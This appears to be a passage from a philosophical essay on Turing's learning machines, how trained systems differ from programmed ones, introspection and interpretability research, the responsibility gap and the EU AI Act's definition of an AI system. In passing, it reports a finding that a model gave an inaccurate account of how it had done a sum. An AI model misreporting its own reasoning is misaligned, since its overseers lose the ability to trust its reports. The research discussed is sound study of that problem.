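Turing made a comparable point about intelligence. In 1948 he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. His example was chess against one of his paper machines, with a person following the rules. One opponent might consider its play intelligent, while another who had found out the rules would not. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, concludes that intelligence was for him a response-dependent concept, like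 colour on some theories. Roughly, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted version of the test, provided the computer could exist in the actual world. (The last condition excludes imaginary machines that look up every possible conversation in an impossibly large table.)

If Proudfoot is right, the community contributes something to every machine that takes the test, because it supplies the interrogators. The paper machine in Turing's example was a program somebody had written by hand.

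### Children of the Web

The claim about community is stronger as a claim about what a system learns. Turing expected a machine to learn from teachers. In *Language processing in humans and computers*, Pavlovic thinks Turing got this wrong because he didn't foresee the Web. People put an enormous amount of what they knew on the Web, and programs called crawlers collected the text for search engines and later for language models. Pavlovic calls chatbots "children of the Web" and contrasts them with expert systems, whose rules specialists wrote by hand.

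On one account, a language model depends on a community for its subject matter as well as its style. A person says "cow" because she has a cow in mind. A chatbot that learned only from text has never seen a cow, and it outputs the word because it is a likely continuation of the words before. But the text it learned from came from people who had seen cows, so its words refer to things only indirectly, through other people's words.

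Turing came close to describing this kind of learning in 1948. Discussing irregular verbs, he said that long experience lets people apply very complicated rules "without being able to enunciate them at all". He suspected that his P-type machines might behave similarly, and thought built-in teaching procedures could not help with this. Language models learn "went" and "brought" in much the same way, from many examples and without a stated rule.

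It is unclear whether this counts as education. To illustrate how self-contained these systems are, Pavlovic says that aliens with a spaceship behind the Moon could crawl the Web, build neural networks, and train them to speak perfect English on our favourite topics. Nobody on Earth would have taught or corrected these networks, or even known about them. Yet if the aliens used the same text and procedure as a company on Earth, they would get the same model, and no test of its answers would tell the two apart. The human community would have contributed a great deal to the aliens' model, but only through its writing.

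In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in ordinary human society. He calls the process of acquiring a society's ways "socialisation". One reason to take his view seriously is that languages keep changing, as speakers invent words and others adopt or ignore them. Someone who knows a language only from a record knows only the usage of the time when the record was made.

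But Collins's argument has fared badly as a prediction about fluency. Chatbots that have never been part of a society write fluent English on almost any subject. Collins could reply that a sufficiently demanding test would still expose them. He may be right, but the test would have to get harder as the machines improve. His point about membership is stronger. Members of a society help decide what counts as correct, whereas a frozen model can only apply what others had decided by the time it was trained. The model may still have some influence. Pavlovic observes that networks absorb our thoughts, rearrange them and feed them back to us, and people who read a chatbot's prose every day may come to write like it.

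### A technology or a pupil

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of large AI models chiefly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that many others have produced. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all.

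On this view, the community contributes a great deal, because nearly everything useful in a model comes from other people. The view also implies that "teaching" is the wrong word for training, because training a model is like putting books in a library, which doesn't educate the library.

The comparison explains why a model can know so much without having done anything, but it fits some uses better than others. A library can't answer a question that none of its books discusses, but when Pavlovic asked a chatbot to summarise in Shakespearean verse one of his papers on quantum measurement, it produced 28 lines that no author had written. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a market also produces prices that nobody had in mind. A model is harder to treat as a library when a company runs it as an agent for long tasks, although the company arguably still built the agent out of a cultural technology.

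People deliberately instruct the model after it has learned to predict text. They may write example answers for it to imitate, or compare two of its answers and choose the better one. Sterrett discusses two earlier systems that also relied to some extent on human guidance and feedback at various points in their learning: NELL, a program that started reading the Web continuously in 2010, and Watson, IBM's champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

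The clearest case of instruction in values is Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The latest version, published in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains reasons, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), which describes the company's original method, shows how a written text can change a model's weights. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The learning rule then shifts the weights towards the rewritten answer. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices serve as the reward.

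This is much closer to education than reading the Web is, because somebody decided what the pupil should learn and wrote down why. It also resembles Turing's proposal that once a child machine can follow a language, a teacher should use that language to give it most of its lessons.

There is reason to be cautious about the comparison, because the learning rule shifts the weights towards the preferred answers whether or not the reasons in the document are good. With a different document, the same procedure would instil different values. Parents can also bring children up to believe things for bad reasons, so training could still count as upbringing in a broad sense. But we usually hope that an educated person accepts a reason because it is a good one, and the procedure doesn't test for that.

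A constitution comes from a company, not from the community at large. A few people choose its contents and try to make the model follow it, which is close to what designers do. Training on a constitution therefore gives the claim about community less support than training on the Web, where nobody was teaching. The Web supplied more knowledge than any designer could have written down, while a constitution is short enough for a few people to write.

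### Introspection and critical reflection

González Fernández doubts that any of this could turn a child machine into an adult mind. He argues that an adult can examine her own thinking and question the rules she follows. He thinks algorithms can't produce this ability because they run automatically and can be followed without insight.

González Fernández's main example is a machine told to find an odd number by adding two odd numbers. The machine tries 1 and 1, then 1 and 3, and so on forever. People soon realise that the task is impossible and stop. He attributes this to introspection, which leads to critical reflection, and compares the process with the questioning by which Socrates led people to see that their statements made no sense. He concludes that without introspection, the child machine would never understand that some problems have no solution.

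The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had asked for something similar in a 1949 lecture. Proudfoot quotes his demand that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Turing replied in *The Times* that he didn't see why a computer should not enter any field that the human intellect covers.

The example of the odd numbers doesn't show what González Fernández wants it to. Every odd number is twice some whole number plus one, so the sum of two odd numbers is

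(2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2 × (*a* + *b* + 1)

which is even. A program can carry out this piece of algebra. One that checked for such obstacles before it began a search would refuse the task at once. The person who sees the problem is also thinking about numbers, and she doesn't need to look into her own mind to do it.

No program can detect every search that will never end, since that would solve the halting problem. Following Roger Penrose, González Fernández holds that people use conscious insight to know whether a procedure will stop. But despite their insight, mathematicians still don't know whether the search for twin primes goes on for ever. Nobody has shown that people can settle all such questions, as Turing pointed out in his reply to the mathematical objection.

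The general argument also has a gap, because the fact that someone can follow an algorithm without insight doesn't imply that no algorithm produces insight. Nerve cells fire without understanding anything, yet a brain made of them understands some things. González Fernández relies on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and knows by introspection that he doesn't understand the questions. In a note, though, González Fernández says that this thought experiment raises reasonable doubt about the claim that a program could have a mind, but that it is less clear that it disproves the claim.

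He directs the objection at "classical" AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. He submitted the paper in July 2021, before ChatGPT, and it appeared in 2025. If the argument works at all, it should also apply to trained networks, since they run algorithms too. It would then be an objection to machine minds in general and would give taught machines no advantage.

Researchers have since tested whether language models have any access to their own internal states. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, and it could produce similar descriptions whatever was going on inside it. An experimenter therefore needs an independent way of knowing what the internal state is.

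Jack Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, set this up in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a text in capital letters, and subtracted the activity for a similar text in ordinary letters. The difference was a pattern that represented capitals or shouting. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In the successful trials, the model immediately reported one and named its topic, before the pattern had influenced any text that the model could have used to guess what had happened.

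Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials with injections of the right strength at the right layer of the network. It usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones could make its answers incoherent. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes surprisingly close to meeting Jefferson's demand. He put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on a check of its earlier internal states, not only on whether the word fits the text.

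In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences and words. If a model could look inward, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another model with nearly the same knowledge, but they found no evidence of this.

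The two studies used different models and different tests, so both results may be right. Lindsey's positive result is limited because the ability failed in about four trials out of five, he tested his own company's models, and the injections are unlike anything that happens in normal use. He doesn't claim that the models are conscious, and consciousness is González Fernández's main concern. But his results are evidence against the idea that a system running an algorithm can't report on its internal states at all. As far as anyone knows, nobody set out to teach the models this ability.

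Critical reflection may depend more on other people than introspection does. González Fernández models it on Socrates' method, which requires one person to make a statement and another to question it. People presumably learn to question themselves partly by being questioned. When a model in training criticises its answers against a written principle, it follows some of the same steps, though it cannot question the principle itself during the exercise.

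### Two senses of "real learning"

Some of these disagreements depend on what "learning" means. Kodelja distinguishes two questions people may have in mind when they ask whether machine learning is real learning. One is whether it is learning at all or only called that. The other is whether it reaches the highest form of human learning, in which the learner understands what she has learned and can justify it.

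For the weaker sense, Kodelja cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, under which a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The perceptron that learned OR meets this definition because it went from getting one case right to getting four right. Kodelja sees no good reason to deny that this is learning, since almost everyone accepts that animals learn and that people learn by rote.

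For the stronger sense, he describes a definition by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent has really learned a function on the whole numbers only if it understands the function's formal definition, can give the function's value for every number, and can prove that those values are correct. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that no existing machine learning is real learning.

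By this very high standard, an eight-year-old who adds correctly but has never seen a proof hasn't really learned addition, and neither have most adults. Language models can now state definitions and write out proofs, so two of the conditions look closer to being met than they did when Kodelja wrote in 2019. People still dispute whether a model understands the definitions it states.

Kodelja's distinction resolves part of the disagreement with González Fernández, who uses "learn" in something like the stronger sense when he says that a child machine could not learn to be an adult. His objection is therefore consistent with the perceptron having learned something in the weaker sense.

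Neither sense requires a community. A drone circuit or a draughts program can improve with experience in the weaker sense without a teacher, and a hermit could in principle find a proof alone. A related definition that Kodelja quotes from Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu comes closer to requiring one, because it counts something as learned only if the learner has a justification that is "cogent, expressible, surveyable". Other people usually survey the justification and find the mistakes in it, and they can do this whether a proof comes from a handwritten program or a trained model.

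## What makers know about a trained system, and what they answer for

People can survey a proof that a machine prints even when they can't survey the machine itself. The makers' understanding of a machine matters to an objection that Ada Lovelace raised in the 1840s. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

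Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He acknowledged that a critic could credit the surprise to him instead of the machine. His better point was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means immediately knowing everything that follows from it. A programmer can tell a computer to print the millionth digit of π without knowing which digit it will be.

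That programmer at least knows the method. The teacher of a learning machine knows less about it. Turing wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. For example, someone can train a network to read handwriting, and rightly expect it to recognise most digits, without being able to write down a rule that separates a hasty 4 from a 9.

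A defender of Lovelace could answer that the machine still does only what its learning rule orders. That is true, but it makes "what we know how to order" include anything a machine might learn to do, so the objection no longer sets a limit on what learning machines can do.

### Two accounts of Turing's reply

Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, finds in this reply the condition that a computer thinks only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Abramson calls this the epistemic-limitation condition, and connects Turing's learning machines with Lovelace's objection, not with the mathematical one.

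To show why the last clause matters, he imagines a composer who writes a program that outputs symphonies she composed years before. She tells nobody how it works and dies as the computer starts. Although nobody alive can predict the music, nobody would say the computer had composed it. Abramson concludes that Turing must have meant a kind of unpredictability that remains after reading the program. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing did say that if a program we gave a machine led it to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something.

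There is less evidence for a strict condition. In 1952 Turing said that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand, and he drew a conclusion only "if this is right". He seems to have been trying out an idea more than laying down a requirement.

In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves (2022) explains the reply by its history. In November 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree protested in *The Times* against the phrase "electronic brain", and the *Daily Telegraph* interviewed him and Turing about the planned ACE. Hartree said the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing foresaw a time, perhaps in thirty years, when asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man.

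Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning by Turing before that month, although Turing had been talking about machine intelligence since at least December 1945. In his lecture of February 1947, Turing granted that machines carry out only the processes we instruct them to, and that people had so far given them only jobs the user fully understood. He then asked whether machines had to be used this way. On Gonçalves's account, Turing accepted the premise he later found in Lovelace and used learning to resist the conclusion. The timing is suggestive but not decisive, since Turing was already writing about learning to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby around the time of the interviews.

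*Passed the Turing Test*, also by Gonçalves, goes further and treats preprogrammed machines as irrelevant to Turing's test, because they amount to having a man inside. But Turing was discussing a teacher who plans the result in advance when he made the remark about a hidden man. Lovelace's objection still applies to a learning machine with such a teacher, and a program written by hand can escape it if its author could not foresee what the program would do.

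### Rice's theorem

Hand-written programs of this kind are common. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. "Behaviour" here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't cover features of a program's text, such as its number of lines.

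Turing's question from the mathematical objection, whether a machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything, is a convenient example. Suppose a checking program could read any program and report correctly whether it ever answers "Yes". To find out whether program 70 halts on input 12, we write a new program that works as follows:

1. Ignore the question and run program 70 on input 12.
2. If that run ends, answer "Yes".

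The new program outputs "Yes" for every question if program 70 halts on input 12, and otherwise never outputs an answer. The checker's report on the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

The same construction works for other behaviours. To show that no checker can always tell whether a program would ever reveal a password, replace the second instruction with "reveal the password". (The construction needs a behaviour that a program which never answers doesn't have. If such a program does have it, one applies the argument to the opposite behaviour.)

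The theorem applies no matter who or what produced the program, so unpredictability doesn't distinguish trained systems from other programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, and can do so easily for the four-rule adding machine. Programmers who need certainty write programs in restricted forms that they know how to check.

A frozen neural network is in one respect easier to analyze than programs in general. A single pass through it always ends after a fixed number of steps, so one could in principle settle any question about its immediate answers by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a check, but the amount of computation makes it impractical.

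### Writing rules and choosing targets

Programming and training still give makers different things to inspect. Somebody who programs a lift might write "if anyone has waited five minutes, send the nearest free lift". Another engineer can read that line, ask why the limit is five minutes rather than three, and change it. Somebody who trains a lift controller chooses a target, such as a low total waiting time, and the traffic the controller will learn from. The learning rule then produces a list of numbers, and the engineers test the controller to find out what it does.

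Suppose a company trains a language model to carry out long tasks and wants it to open only the files its user has given it. The company has to run the model to find out whether it keeps to those files, because nobody can look up in its weights what it will treat as off limits.

The difference is one of degree. Programmers also find many of their mistakes by testing, and some old programs have millions of lines that no living person has read. Abramson remarks that debugging is a struggle because a programmer can have a complete record of a machine's state without knowing what the program does in general. But unlike weights, the lines of a program were written for people as well as machines, and someone with enough time can read them.

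### How much researchers can read from weights

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias called neural networks black boxes. He said we can't look at the information stored in a network and, more importantly, can't see what information is missing from it. Interpretability researchers have since made some progress on the first problem.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, studies the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one at a time explains little. The researchers instead trained a second network to imitate the blocks of the model that process each position in the text separately. This network has 30 million components, called features, and only a few are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas.

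For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened which others and drew the result as a diagram. They tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

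The model's method of adding 36 and 59, which nobody had programmed, was less expected. One set of features estimated the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer was the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

These mechanisms are readable, and the experiments with swapped features are good evidence that the model uses them. But the researchers reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method doesn't explain why attention picks out some positions and not others, and whatever the substitute network fails to imitate appears in the diagram as unexplained error. Each diagram also covers only one prompt. It can show that the model used Texas, but it can't rule out that something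 in the weights would cause trouble on another prompt, so Matthias's second problem remains.

### Trained systems and agents

Matthias discusses neural networks and autonomous agents together, as types of learning automata. But a system can be trained without being an agent. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails labelled by people. Once trained, it takes in an email, outputs "spam" or "not spam", and stops. The learning rule reduced the filter's errors during training, but the filter itself isn't trying to reduce anything, and its behaviour doesn't depend on whether its owner's inbox gets better or worse.

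Conversely, people can write an agent by hand. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes programming languages made for this purpose. The programmer supplies initial beliefs, goals, and plans, each plan with a condition for using it. The program then repeatedly updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, chooses a plan that suits its goals and beliefs, and carries out a step.

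A hospital robot might have the goal of delivering medicine to a ward. Its programmer wrote one plan that takes the corridor if the robot believes the corridor is clear, and another that takes the courtyard if it believes the corridor is blocked. Halfway down the corridor, the robot's sensors detect a bed in the way. The program updates the robot's belief, drops the first plan, and sends the robot through the courtyard. The robot has learned nothing, but it pursues a goal and changes its route when it meets an obstacle.

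Besides any training, an agent needs a goal, up-to-date information about its surroundings, and ways to change them. The results of each action must also affect its choice of the next. A thermostat meets all these conditions in a very simple way, so agency in this sense comes in degrees. A language model that answers one question has little of it. If engineers put the same model in a program that lets it run commands, shows it the results and calls it again until a task is finished, the system has much more agency, although the model's weights haven't changed.

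A system can therefore be both a tool and an agent, although the title of Margaryan's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* suggests otherwise. The hospital robot is an agent in the engineer's sense and also the hospital's tool. Calling it an agent doesn't mean it can be blamed when the medicine arrives late.

Bordini and colleagues, who work on languages for programming agents, argue that hand-written agents are easier to understand and verify than learned ones. They offer this as a viewpoint, not the result of a comparison. They also suggest combining the two, with some behaviours learned and the supervising decisions programmed, which matters for responsibility.

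### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for a machine that changes its own rules in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of actions. He calls this the responsibility gap.

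One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in a tall office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system had adjusted its own parameters since installation. He adds that a system which learns by trial and error must make errors.

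The wait may not have been an error. Suppose that fetching the executive would delay 99 other passengers by 20 seconds each, a total of 1,980 seconds, while leaving him for half an hour would add 1,800 seconds. A controller trained to minimise total waiting time should leave him there. The manufacturer chose that target, and could have worked out in advance that it would sometimes make one passenger wait a long time so that the others waited less.

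The manufacturer could also have added a hand-written rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the learned part of the system outputs. Engineers can limit what a machine does without being able to predict its behaviour within those limits.

Another of Matthias's examples weakens his case in a similar way. The designers of a network that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. They couldn't have said which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they had decided which kind of mistake the system would make more often, and they can be asked to defend that decision.

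Matthias grants part of this in a note. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers, but he considers this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. It is a different point, but it answers much of the worry. A company decides whether to train a system, how thoroughly to test it, and whether to release it. It controls these choices even if it can't control a particular output. Deborah Johnson argued similarly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on the complexity of the technology.

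Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about any one lift. But we routinely hold people answerable on statistical grounds. A drug company doesn't know which patients will have a bad reaction, but we still expect it to know roughly how many will, to warn doctors, and to withdraw the drug if the number is too high.

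His account of manuals even suggests that makers of learning machines should answer for more than other makers do. If manufacturers pass responsibility to the operator through the manual, and nobody can write an adequate manual for a machine that keeps learning, then the responsibility stays with the manufacturer.

Part of the gap remains, because a company may test carefully, publish the error rates and add sensible limits, and the system may still hurt someone in a way no reasonable person would have expected. Blaming an engineer for that harm would be unfair. But this also happens with bridges and medicines, and Matthias himself says society bears the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* links the difficulty of finding who is responsible to the complexity of a technology, and hand-written software can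 be complex too.

The EU's 2024 product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

### Where EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act covers "AI systems" and general-purpose AI models but not other software, so lawyers have had to decide which software counts as an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each part of this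 definition.

Under the definition a system "may adapt" but need not, so a frozen model counts. For autonomy, it is enough that the system produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. A spam filter qualifies, so an AI system in law need not be an agent. The main limit on what counts is the requirement that the system "infers". The Commission takes this to cover how people build a system as well as how it runs, and it recognises two families of technique: machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined "to automatically execute operations".

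| System | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | yes | it learned from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | yes | it draws conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge |
| Chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by fixed rules | no | it applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | no | a basic statistical rule does as well |
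| Learned shortcut inside a weather simulation | no | it only speeds up an established method |

The Commission includes the expert system, although people wrote its rules, and excludes the weather shortcut, although it was trained, so it isn't separating trained systems from programmed ones. The chess program is hard to distinguish in principle from the expert system, since both apply human-written rules to situations the rules' writers had not seen. The Commission even lists searching among the operations by which knowledge-based systems reason, and the chess program searches through possible moves. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones it includes.

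Expert systems would be an odd choice if the definition were meant to cover systems whose makers can't read them. Matthias points out that anyone can inspect and correct an expert system's rules. The definition also depends partly on how a system was made. If one engineer trained a small spam filter and another worked out the same weights by hand, only the first filter would have learned from data, and the second would look like a set of rules that a person defined.

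The Commission seems aware that the boundary is rough. It says that the definition shouldn't be applied mechanically, that no complete list of systems on either side is possible, and that its guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The boundary matters less than one might expect because the vast majority of systems that count as AI face no requirements under the Act. Any requirements fall mainly on the provider, who puts the system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Neither can avoid them by showing that the system learned its behaviour.
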